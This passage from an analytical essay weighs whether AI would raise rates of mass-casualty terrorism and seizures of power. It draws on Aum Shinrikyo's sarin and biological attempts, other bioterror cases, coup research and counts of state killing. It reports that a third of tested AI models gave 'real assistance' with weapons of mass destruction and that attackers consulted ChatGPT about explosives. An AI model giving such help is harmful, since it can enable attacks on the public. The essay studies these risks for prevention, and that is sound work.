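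Asahara justified these murders with a doctrine called *poa*. The word originally referred to rituals that help a dead person's spirit towards a better rebirth. In Aum's version, a spiritual master could have people killed as a kindness, to stop them committing sins that would condemn them to hell. Aum also taught that everyone living in the ordinary world was accumulating bad karma, so the doctrine could justify killing almost anyone.

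In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. Former members told staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he was confident of winning (*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1995). He received about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes, and not even all his followers voted for him. He blamed a conspiracy. Within weeks the cult had set up a biological weapons laboratory, and he was teaching that only Aum's members could be saved and that mass destruction was needed to purify the world.

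Japan's Ministry of Justice also names the election defeat as one of the triggers for arming the cult. Asahara had ordered the deaths of four people before the election, so the defeat cannot explain why he was willing to kill, but it helps to explain why his targets grew from individual critics to the public.

### Members, money and scientists

Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* puts its following in Russia and elsewhere at another 30,000. About 1,100 people lived in its communes as monks and nuns. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the murders and attacks, or about one in 800 of the Japanese members. Other followers staffed the weapons laboratories, probably often without knowing the laboratories' purpose.

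Estimates of the cult's wealth range from $300 million to $1 billion, according to the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*. The money came from new members' savings, tax-exempt businesses, fraud and extortion. Legal recognition as a religion in 1989 helped by bringing tax breaks and making the police reluctant to investigate. The Senate staff put Aum's net worth in 1989 at less than $4.3 million.

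The cult recruited scientists and other professionals, although many were young and had little practical experience. Seiichi Endo, who had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, led the biological work. The chemist Masami Tsuchiya was central to producing the nerve gas sarin. Ikuo Hayashi, one of the subway attackers, was a senior heart surgeon. Tomomasa Nakagawa, another doctor, helped kill the Sakamoto family and later said he had felt elated that Asahara had chosen him.

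These careers count against Amodei's argument that people able to carry out such attacks usually have too much to lose. Hayashi and Nakagawa had a lot to lose, but they gave up most of it when they joined, before anyone asked them to kill. Very few educated people join such groups, so Amodei may still be right about most professionals.

### Why the biological attacks failed

Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum's chemical weapons, because those had killed people. Apparently nobody questioned the leading members in detail about the biological programme until Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of it. The study's report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row. It is the best account available, though it depends on what they remembered, or chose to admit, more than a decade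 later.

Aum seriously tried to use two biological weapons, botulinum toxin (a bacterial poison) and anthrax. In 1990 members sprayed a liquid they hoped contained the toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice. Later that year, police arrested three of the cult's leaders for land fraud. The others took this to mean a raid was coming and dismantled the weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them.

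The programme resumed in 1992. That October, members travelled to Congo to look for the Ebola virus. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax and then botulinum toxin again, but neither caused any known human casualties. Some members accidentally breathed in the anthrax material and stayed healthy.

Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. But he calls the failure "over determined", meaning that several other mistakes would each probably have prevented mass casualties. Part of the problem was that Endo had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. Danzig told Global Security Newswire, in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), that this kind of work requires "a hands-on feel" that people can't get from written instructions.

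Aum also showed poor judgement. It tested its supposed toxin on mice, which showed no ill effects, and sprayed it anyway. Its leaders also spread their efforts over fantastic projects, including plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and an earthquake machine, and bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium. Bleek describes them as having short attention spans and little interest in technical difficulties.

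It is therefore hard to infer from Aum's failure how a similar group would do with AI. Bergen reports that when the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction, a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack. An AI adviser might have corrected some of Endo's errors, but it would have done less to help a leadership that ignored its own test results.

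### The sarin attacks

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked as planned. In the autumn of 1994 the cult tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to get it running again.

On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in a residential district of Matsumoto, in central Japan, killing seven people and injuring more than 500. An eighth victim died in 2008. The main targets were judges hearing a civil case against Aum. According to WWRN's *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*, the court found that Asahara also intended to kill other residents. Police first suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims, which gave the cult time to prepare another attack.

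By early 1995, newspapers had reported traces of sarin near Aum's main commune, and the cult got rid of most of its stock. In March the leaders learned that the police were preparing a raid. On the morning of 20 March, five members released sarin on five subway trains that passed through Kasumigaseki, the Tokyo government district where the police have their headquarters. Japan's Ministry of Justice describes the attack as an attempt to prevent the raid.

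The ministry puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, counting everyone who received compensation as injured. Another victim died in 2020, according to AFP's *Japan victims voice fears 30 years after sarin subway attack*. The court convicted Asahara of only 12 of the deaths and 14 serious injuries, partly because prosecutors had narrowed the charges to shorten the trial.

So few people died partly because the cult made the sarin in a hurry, which left it impure, and released it by a crude method. Hospitals also treated thousands of people quickly. The leaders had shown they were willing to kill hundreds or thousands of commuters, but their immediate aim was to delay the police, and they planned the attack only two days in advance.

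### Mass death or state power?

In 2004 the Tokyo District Court sentenced Asahara to death for crimes that killed 27 people. The charges covered 19 deaths from sarin and eight murders of individuals. The judge also found that Asahara had planned for Aum to kill almost everyone in Tokyo with 70 tons of sarin and establish a kingdom under him (The Daily Star, 2004). According to The Irish Times' *Death sentence for leader of doomsday cult*, the plan was to drop the sarin from helicopters. Aum owned one large military helicopter and never made more than a small fraction of that amount of sarin.

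The court attributed the murders to Asahara's ambition "to rule Japan as its savior and king", as quoted by The Japan Times. Aum's organisation supports this reading. In June 1994, the month of the Matsumoto attack, the cult declared that it had seceded from Japan and set up a government of 22 ministries, with Endo in charge of health. Asahara took a title that suggested both the spiritual role of the old emperors and the political power of the shoguns. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also concluded that the leaders were willing to kill hundreds of thousands of people and expected to emerge as the supreme power in Japan.

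There are reasons for caution about the motive. Asahara said almost nothing useful at his trial, so the judge had to infer what he wanted from his sermons and his followers' testimony. The Senate staff wrote only seven months after the attack, before most of the trials had finished and without access to the defendants. Japanese officials also had a legal reason to emphasise a plot against the state. They were trying to ban Aum under a 1952 law against subversion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Evidence Against Cult Fabricated, Japanese Guru Testifies*, but the attempt failed.

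The US State Department's *Aum Supreme Truth (Aum)* (2000) says the group "aims to take over Japan and then the world", but the court's findings, as newspapers reported them, concern only Japan. Yasui (2015), in *The Shadow of Japanese Ultranationalism*, accepts that Aum seems to have aimed to overthrow the government, but calls its strategy extremely childish and finds an enormous gap between its ends and its means.

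Asahara's religious motive is also well documented. His followers carried out the 1990 attacks to punish voters who had rejected him, and his sermons presented the death of unbelievers as deserved and good for them. He did not want to kill everyone, because he expected his followers to survive. Most plausibly, he wanted both mass death and power. Killing most of Tokyo would have removed the existing state, and the doctrine of *poa* made the killing holy. The two attacks that killed people had a third purpose, to protect the cult from judges and the police.

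Aum counts as a would-be mass killer in the historical argument, but its leader, Asahara, also belongs among the people who tried to gain political power, first legally and then violently. He never held office, so he would not appear in counts of leaders who overstayed their terms. He also does not appear in the usual lists of coup-makers, because he never openly moved against the head of government. With a working weapon, he might have both carried out a massacre and seized power.

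### Five other cases

R.I.S.E. was a small group in Chicago led by two college students, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, aged 19 and 18. They thought humanity was destroying nature and planned to kill nearly everyone with disease, leaving a chosen few to start again. They later reduced the plan to poisoning the water supply of Chicago and nearby cities. They had some bacterial cultures and access to laboratories through college and hospital work, but almost no money and perhaps half a dozen recruits. Two recruits informed the authorities, and police arrested the leaders in January 1972. Ordinary water treatment would probably have prevented mass casualties even if nobody had informed on them.

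The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, wanted to win a county election in Oregon, where several thousand of them lived on a ranch with its own clinic and laboratory. In the autumn of 1984, some of their leaders contaminated food in ten restaurants with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed no one. The attack was a trial run for a plan to keep other voters at home on election day. The leaders also brought in thousands of homeless people to vote for their candidates, but gave up on the election after officials blocked the new registrations. Investigators did not establish the cause of the outbreak until the commune's leaders turned on one another a year later.

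This group had enough skill to carry out its plan, which was not intended to kill. It is the clearest case of people using a biological weapon to gain political power, though they wanted only a seat on a county commission.

Al-Qaeda had larger ambitions. In 2002 its spokesman, Sulaiman Abu Ghaith, claimed a right to kill four million Americans, and in May 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd issued a religious ruling approving the use of weapons of mass destruction against American civilians. The group's laboratory in Afghanistan is better evidence of intent than these statements. From 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, directed a biological programme and recruited at least two people with scientific training. The American-led invasion of late 2001 ended the work there, and no evidence has emerged that al-Qaeda ever had a dangerous strain of anthrax.

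Zawahiri wrote in a memo that al-Qaeda became interested in these weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded from his own failures that Americans had exaggerated the threat to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

The Islamic State had by far the most resources. According to Bergen, it had some 30,000 fighters and at one point controlled, and could tax, more people than live in New York City. It used crude chlorine weapons dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, but at much lower concentrations than armies used in the First World War. Coalition forces bombed its facilities, captured or killed some of the people in charge and eventually took back its territory. The group was willing to commit massacres, but it used chemicals mainly on the battlefield, and its guns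 and bombs killed far more people.

The anthrax letters sent to journalists and two senators in 2001, which killed five people, came from someone with much greater skill. The FBI held Bruce Ivins solely responsible. He worked on anthrax in a US Army laboratory and killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The bureau suggested that he wanted to revive interest in a vaccine he had helped develop. The sender advised some of the recipients to take an antibiotic, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to kill as many people as possible. Peter Bergen points out that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed almost ten times as many people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

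### Did they lack the will or the skill?

The table separates the two explanations for each case. "Skill" means the ability to kill on a mass scale with the weapon in question, and the last column shows how strong the evidence is.

| Case | Will to cause mass death | Skill | What stopped or limited it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Yes, from 1990 | Very poor with disease, partial with sarin | Technical failure, then mass arrests | High on will and skill; moderate on the wish to rule |
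| R.I.S.E. | Yes, on paper | Very poor | Two recruits informed on the leaders | Moderate; the police acted before any attack |
| Rajneeshees | No, they wanted people to be ill | Enough for their own aim | They abandoned the plan | High; the organisers pleaded guilty |
| Al-Qaeda | Probably | Poor | The invasion of Afghanistan | Moderate; public threats exceed the physical evidence |
| Islamic State | Yes in general, but not clearly with chemicals | Poor | Low-quality weapons and military defeat | High on skill, moderate on will |
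| Anthrax letters | Probably not | High, though untested at that scale | The sender's own choices | Moderate on the culprit, low on the motive |

Researchers are most confident about cases in which several participants confessed and investigators found the laboratory. The case of the anthrax letters is the least certain, because there was no trial. A 2011 review by the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

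No one in the six cases had both a clear wish for mass death and the skill to cause it. This is only weak support for Amodei's view that the two seldom occur together. No terrorist has ever caused mass death with a biological or chemical weapon, so every known case had to lack something. The same pattern would also appear if will and skill were unrelated and both were rare.

The table counts against the simplest form of the historical argument, which holds that few people have attempted such attacks because few want mass death. Aum and R.I.S.E. wanted mass death, al-Qaeda probably did too, and all three mainly lacked skill or time. The people in the other three cases had limited aims, which better tools might not have changed.

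Most of these groups and individuals also sought power. Asahara wanted to rule Japan, the Rajneeshees wanted to control a county, and the Islamic State governed a territory. Al-Qaeda hoped that driving the United States out of the Middle East would eventually make way for an Islamic state. Even Schwandner and Pera imagined deciding who would survive to found a new society. Only the sender of the anthrax letters had no apparent ambition for political power. Most of the groups did not have to choose between seeking power and killing on a mass scale, because they saw one as a way to achieve the other.

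### How the motive forms, and how common it is

Aum's motive for mass murder developed over several years. Its leaders covered up an accident, killed a witness and then a critic, and only later attacked the public. Bleek argues that each crime made the next one easier and tied the participants more closely to the group, because anyone who left would be a suspect. Aum began as a yoga group, and a survey of these participants in 1985 would probably have found nobody who wanted to cause mass casualties.

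The histories also suggest that plotters need accomplices but are endangered by them. Schwandner and Pera failed because they needed recruits, and two of those recruits went to the authorities. Asahara had defectors killed or kidnapped, which eventually drew police attention. An AI system that replaced human helpers would remove some of this risk, as it might for a president planning a self-coup. But a person who worked alone with such a system would not face the group pressure that turned Aum's doctors into killers.

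Case histories cannot show how common it is for groups or individuals to seek mass death. Researchers study Aum because it was so unusual, and they know little about similar groups that broke up early, lost interest or never attracted attention. Japan had recognised about 200,000 religious groups by 1995, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and only one is known to have tried to kill on a mass scale. That proportion is also a poor base rate, because most of the groups had neither Aum's money nor its beliefs about the end of the world. Japanese journalists spent years looking for "the next Aum", but none of the groups they labelled that way had shown violent tendencies.

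Officials and experts in the United States made a similar mistake on a larger scale. *Globally Aum* (Reader 2012) describes how the cult became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services around the world. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* reports that, after the Tokyo attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. Three decades later, no chemical or biological attack by terrorists has killed more than a few dozen people.

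## What actors did once they had the means

The historical argument assumes that motives stay the same when new tools arrive. Counts of coups and attacks are a poor test of this because most people never had a realistic chance of carrying out either. A better test is what people did when they already had the means or suddenly got them.

### Trained biologists

More people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago, as Transformer points out, yet no biological attack in the United States since then has killed more people than the anthrax letters of 2001. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a risk assessment that listed 24 crimes with biological agents between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. That is about one of each a year, and many of the incidents were only hoaxes or threats. Binder's records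 of CBRN plots show a decline since about 2000, whereas attacks should have become more common as the profession grew if every biologist had the same small chance of becoming an attacker.

This is good evidence that training in biology does not make people want to kill, but much weaker evidence about how often people who could start a pandemic would choose to, because very few biologists could. In 2017 scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. If 5,000 people in the world have had comparable skills since then, they have accumulated about 45,000 person-years without an attack, which puts their true rate of attack below roughly one in 15,000 a year. If 100 million people had the same ability and attacked at that upper limit, there would be more than 6,000 attacks a year. The true rate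 is surely far lower, but too few people have had the ability for us to infer that from their record.

Biologists have also spent years studying under supervisors and working beside colleagues who might notice something wrong. An AI system could give similar skills to people who have done neither. But most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI, than about novices.

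Novices probably still lacked the means to carry out a biological attack in mid-2025. The non-profit Active Site asked 153 of them to attempt laboratory tasks, some with a leading AI model of that time and some with only the internet. Between 5 and 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. But Amodei reports that in Anthropic's own tests from the same period, models may have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If novices' chance of success was very low to begin with, most would still fail even if it tripled. The lack of AI-assisted biological attacks up to then is therefore weak evidence of how many novices would want to carry one out, and models have improved greatly since.

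### Cars, drones and chatbots

Driving into a crowd takes no special skill and very little money. Olga Hepnarová killed eight people with a truck in Prague in 1973, but for decades few others used the method. Al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire* recommended it in 2010, and the Islamic State's spokesman did so in 2014. In July 2016, a delivery driver killed 86 people with a truck in Nice. Over the next 13 months, attackers drove vehicles into crowds in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona.

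Trucks were no easier to get in 2016 than in 2006. Some people must have been willing to kill strangers all along but had not thought of this method, or doubted it would work until they saw an example. The Barcelona attackers had already decided to kill before they chose vans. They had planned to use bombs and switched to vans after an accidental explosion destroyed their explosives.

Almost anyone could have used a vehicle as a weapon, yet for decades few people did, so a few quiet years after AI makes a new kind of attack possible would not show that nobody wants to carry it out. But even when vehicle attacks were most common, only a tiny number of the more than a billion people who can drive attacked a crowd.

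Terrorist groups have been quicker to adopt drones. In 2016 and 2017 the Islamic State dropped small bombs from commercial quadcopters in Iraq, only a few years after cheap models went on sale. According to CSIS, the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab in 2023, and videos from 2025 show the group training others to do the same.

Byman and Subrahmanian argue in the CSIS brief that terrorist groups adopt technology rather than invent it, and mostly prefer tools that companies or armies have already tested. Even the attacks of September 11 combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to increase sophisticated attacks dramatically. They also expect it to help police and intelligence agencies find plotters.

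The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that attackers have taken up AI quickly:

- The Islamic State has circulated a "Guide to AI Tools and Risks" to its supporters and trained some of them in person. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies writes in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that its operatives have asked AI for help with bombs and with remote-controlled vehicles to deliver them.
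- Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, has used AI to plan attacks and fix weapons, according to research that Brobst cites.
- Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosives.
- A soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had consulted ChatGPT. The police called it the first known case of someone using the chatbot to help build an explosive device. He killed only himself.

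The cases are varied enough to be convincing, although Brobst's article is an opinion piece that urges AI companies to take conventional attacks more seriously, and the Delhi allegations come from a charge sheet. They don't contradict Byman and Subrahmanian, who themselves report that the Islamic State's Afghan branch has run AI courses for its propagandists since 2023. Attackers used a commercial product for things they already did, mainly propaganda and bombs. No one with access to AI in these cases abandoned explosives for a weapon that could kill thousands.

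This fits the assumption that motives are stable. It would be stronger evidence if the attackers could have obtained such a weapon, but most of them probably could not. Company safeguards are only part of the reason. An attacker could download any of the 368,944 text-generation models that the website Hugging Face hosted on 26 May 2026, but would still need a laboratory and the patience to work in one.

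### Why successful terrorists look educated

Amodei argues that a selection effect explains why many known terrorists are educated, since difficult attacks succeed only when the attackers are skilled. The invented figures below illustrate how strong this effect can be.

| | Skilled people | Unskilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Share who want to attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
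| Would-be attackers | 1 | 990 |
| Chance of success now | 50% | 0.01% |
| Expected successes now | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected successes if AI gives everyone a 50% chance | 0.5 | 495 |

In this example, skilled people are one-tenth as likely as unskilled people to want an attack, yet they carry out five out of six successful attacks. Someone who studied only the successful attackers would conclude that terrorism attracts the educated. If AI removed the need for skill, the number of successful attacks would rise more than 800-fold, even with no change in anyone's motives.

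If Amodei is right, people who succeed at difficult attacks should be more skilled than people who fail at them or choose easy ones. The evidence mostly fits this. Binder found that CBRN plotters, most of whom achieved little, generally knew little chemistry or biology. The Berlin truck attacker was a failed asylum seeker with a criminal record, and the man who drove into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge in 2017 had several convictions for violence. By contrast, the well-educated jihadists in Bergen and Pandey's study were responsible for attacks that succeeded, so the selection effect would distort that kind of sample.

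The effect explains how most successful terrorists could be educated even if ability and motive were negatively correlated, but it is not evidence for that correlation. If the skilled people in the table were as likely as everyone else to want an attack, ten of them would, and they would account for about 98 per cent of successes, so observers would still see mostly educated terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo is an awkward case for Amodei because Seiichi Endo, who ran its biological attacks, had studied virology. Those attacks failed, so looking only at successful attackers cannot explain why he was educated.

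The increase in the last row depends almost entirely on the assumed share of unskilled people who want an attack.

### Fashions in killing

Amodei also argues that murderers copy one another. The wave of vehicle attacks supports him, because these attacks became more common without any change in the weapon.

His own example, the shift from serial killing to mass shooting, is less clear. A serial killer has to avoid arrest for months or years, which DNA profiling, security cameras and phone records have made much harder since the 1980s. Most mass shooters expect to die or be caught, so these changes hardly affect them. Technology may therefore have contributed to the decline of serial killing even if it did not cause the rise in mass shootings. Serial killers and mass shooters may also be different sorts of people, rather than one group that switched methods.

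Binder's data, which run to June 2024, show no surge in attempted biological attacks after the COVID-19 pandemic, although the pandemic showed the world how much harm a virus can do. This suggests that publicity alone is not enough to prompt imitation. Potential imitators may need to see an attacker succeed, as they did in Nice, and no one outside a state programme has yet killed on a large scale with a pathogen.

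New capabilities could also create motives, as talk of easily made biological weapons apparently did at al-Qaeda. Amodei adds that advances in biology might one day allow attacks on particular ancestries, which would appeal to people who would never want a weapon that killed their own side.

Past counts of biological attacks probably understate how many people would attempt one if it became easy. Some people who now use guns or trucks would try, and so would some who now do nothing. But counting everyone who tries to massacre strangers would overstate the number, perhaps greatly, because many of them want a quick attack with a familiar weapon. An average rate is also misleading because attackers imitate one another. After a long quiet period, one famous success could lead to several more attempts within a year or two.

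### Nuclear weapons and state programmes

Some rulers have had the means to cause mass death for decades. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa once did. Since August 1945, their leaders have spent a combined 500 years or so in office with these weapons and have never used them in war. The rule of thumb applied earlier to coups and pilots puts the true rate of use below about 0.6 per cent per leader per year. With nine such leaders, a rate at that limit would still mean about a 5 per cent chance of use somewhere each year, so the record is less reassuring than it may seem.

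Fear of retaliation cannot be the only reason for restraint. The United States lost the Vietnam War and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. But President Harry Truman, the first leader to have the bomb, used it to destroy Hiroshima three weeks after its first test on 16 July 1945.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949. This is the closest historical case to one government holding a decisive weapon that no rival could match. Truman did not try to conquer the Soviet Union or rule the world. However, he had only a few dozen bombs for much of that period, and the Soviet army was very large, so he may never have had a realistic opportunity.

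The record of state biological weapons programmes is less comforting. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list eleven countries that ran offensive programmes between 1915 and 1994, for a total of about 280 programme-years. They count 18 cases of use or possible use up to 2000, or about one for every 15 programme-years. Most cases came before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and many came during wars between great powers. Japan, for example, used plague to start an epidemic in China during the Second World War.

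After that war, states mostly built these weapons without releasing them. The Soviet Union developed agents that were more virulent, harder to diagnose and resistant to treatment. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to make a weapon that could threaten human existence, though they think deterrence could give states a reason to try in a more unstable world.

These leaders were willing to prepare for mass killing but seldom found a use for it. That is some evidence that powerful people will not use every weapon they have. It is much weaker evidence against the risk of power concentration, because a bomb or an epidemic destroys the people and cities a ruler wants to control, while AI systems that carried out surveillance and obeyed orders would help such a ruler at every stage.

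### Do plotters wait until they can win?

If people with political ambitions act only when their chances look good, they should try to seize power more often when those chances improve. Naunihal Singh's theory, which treats a coup as a contest over soldiers' expectations, gives a reason to believe this.

Singh studied every known coup attempt from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had been on both sides of coups in Ghana. Most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) contrasts this with two older views, which compare coups to battles and to elections. Both sides in a coup want to rule the country and neither wants to ruin it in a civil war, so a coup is not much like a battle. An unpopular plotter can win if officers think their colleagues will join, which makes a coup different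 from an election too. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz adds that Singh's theory explains why coups are rarely bloody, since commanders do not want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause.

Two conspiracies in Japan in the early 1930s show how expectations of success affect the decision to attempt a coup. A society of mid-ranking officers planned to kill the country's political leadership with naval bombers and poison gas. According to Orbach, they gave up both times when senior generals withdrew support or seemed ready to resist. Their motive was extreme and their plans were advanced, but a list of coups that included only open attempts would omit both conspiracies.

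Both reviewers think Singh goes too far. Plotters in Turkey seized the state broadcaster in 2016, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the nation by video call, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also argues that beliefs can decide what officers expect. German officers in July 1944 assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive, so the plot collapsed once they learned that he had survived.

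Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, applies similar reasoning to the plotters' own decision. In a simplified version, a plotter gains *B* from success and loses *C* from failure, compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the chance of success, a coup is worth attempting when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If plotters gain as much from success as they lose from failure, acting is worthwhile once their chance of success reaches one-half. Plotters who act as soon as they reach that threshold will succeed about half the time, which matches the record. Capozza argues that this is why the success rate has barely changed while the number of attempts has fallen sharply.

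On this account, AI could greatly increase the number of attempts without making anyone more ambitious. Suppose 100 officers want power and five of them have a better than even chance of taking it. If AI gave 40 of them that chance, there could be eight times as many attempts. But the steady success rate doesn't prove that plotters behave this way. It would also have stayed near one-half if fewer officers wanted power and those who still did had the same chances as before.

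Research on *coup-proofing*, the measures rulers take to protect themselves from their own armies, is a more direct test. Rulers often set up other armed forces, such as a presidential guard, to counterbalance the army. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. It was not associated with fewer attempts, and creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

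This is hard to reconcile with the idea that plotters simply wait for good odds. Officers may act because they see their chance disappearing. If so, the spread of AI could also provoke attempts by people who fear that a rival will soon be impossible to remove.

Other findings are mixed. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) cites a study that found fewer coup attempts in countries with paramilitary forces. It also notes disagreement about when leaders take such measures. If leaders act when they fear a coup, the measures will look less effective than they are. Some studies find that leaders act when the risk is low, which would make the measures look more effective than they are.

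The timing of coups fits the theory better. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* found that plotters in the Middle East and North Africa struck either just after power changed hands or when a ruler had stayed so long that he was a lame duck. At both times, officers have reason to doubt that others will defend the ruler.

Coups may depend less on imitation than vehicle attacks do, because two coups close together can have the same local cause. Singh has called coup contagion a "myth", and in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) he describes how officers in Burkina Faso overthrew a military ruler eight months after he had seized power, saying that he too was failing to defeat the jihadists.

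### The pandemic as an opportunity

Leaders who want more power often use an emergency to get it. About 90 per cent of constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, so most rulers already have this option. After the failed coup of 2016, Erdoğan governed under a state of emergency for two years, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and won a referendum that gave the presidency much greater powers.

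*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The emergency may not have caused all of this increase, because the war or unrest that led to the declaration can also weaken democracy in other ways. A leader who already plans to take more power also has a reason to declare an emergency.

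COVID-19 is a cleaner test because it gave nearly every government an excuse to expand its powers at the same time, whatever its leader had planned. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) tracked 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021 and graded how far their emergency measures violated democratic standards. They recorded each country's worst period and its position at the end.

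| Violations | Worst period | April–June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 countries | 34 countries |
| Minor | 30 | 49 |
| Moderate | 57 | 42 |
| Major | 44 | 19 |

At some point during the pandemic, 98 governments placed major limits on the media, and 39, or 27 per cent, placed moderate or major limits on the legislature. Limits on the legislature are the better indicator of a bid for power, though some of those leaders may only have wanted to act quickly against the virus. Most governments later eased their restrictions, and Kolvani and colleagues concluded that the worst fears for democracy had not come true.

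Part of the reason was resistance. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that courts and parliaments in many democracies weakened emergency measures. In Lesotho, the High Court reversed the prime minister's closure of parliament. President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador defied three court rulings against arbitrary arrests, and his allies removed the judges in May 2021. The two outcomes may have differed because of what each leader could get away with as much as what he wanted.

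International law lets states suspend some human-rights obligations in an emergency if they give formal notice. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) found that backsliding states were more likely to give such notice, but that most states did not use it to increase abuses. The pandemic therefore counts against the idea that nearly every leader will exploit an opportunity to abuse power, but it is a limited test because it gave leaders an excuse without giving them soldiers or officials who would obey any order.

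A Forethought study suggests that leaders may not consider seizing power until they see a clear opportunity. It therefore argues for safeguards, since a leader who never sees an opening may never form the plan. It also expects leaders to push for AI systems loyal to themselves for ordinary reasons, such as getting their policies carried out. A president could then acquire the means for a self-coup before intending to stage one.

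If that is right, past rates probably understate how often rulers will attempt to seize power in future. The 4 to 8 per cent of elected leaders who attempted self-coups did so when they needed the help of many people, any of whom could refuse. The increase in attempts would probably be largest in stable democracies, where few leaders have thought they could succeed. It would be smaller in countries where officers and presidents could already seize power easily, because more of those who wanted to do so have already tried.

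## How often seizures of power and attacks led to mass death

A ranking of dangers depends on how often each event happens and how much harm it does. Deaths are the easiest harm to count. Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, although most people who seized power did not kill on a mass scale.

### Deaths caused by governments and by terrorists

*Mass Atrocities and their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer, 2019) estimates that mass atrocities have killed about 100 million people since 1900, and that terrorism has killed about 380,000 since 1970. The ratio is more than 260 to one, but this exaggerates the gap because only the first figure covers the decades of Hitler and Stalin.

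A fairer comparison starts in 1970. An earlier survey in *Economics of Genocide and International Law* (Anderton and Brauer, 2014) gives estimates of 1.9 million deaths in Cambodia, 800,000 in Rwanda and 400,000 in Darfur. These total 3.1 million, about eight times the toll of all terrorism in the half-century from 1970. Including other cases, such as the Pakistani army's killings in what became Bangladesh in 1971, would probably raise the ratio above ten.

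The best-known totals for the whole century are much higher. The political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the word *democide* for murder by governments, and he counted 169 million victims in *Death by Government* (1994). He later raised the total to 262 million on his website, *20th Century Democide*. He added 38 million deaths from the famine under Mao Zedong, which he had decided to count as killing, and 50 million deaths in European colonies, for which his earlier estimate had been 870,000.

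| Estimate | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rummel, book | 1900–1987 | 169 million |
| Rummel, final total | 1900–1999 | 262 million |
| Anderton and Brauer, all mass atrocities | Since 1900 | About 100 million |
| Anderton and Brauer, 202 cases of killing by states | 1900–2013 | 84 million |
| Anderton and Brauer, terrorism | Since 1970 | 380,000 |

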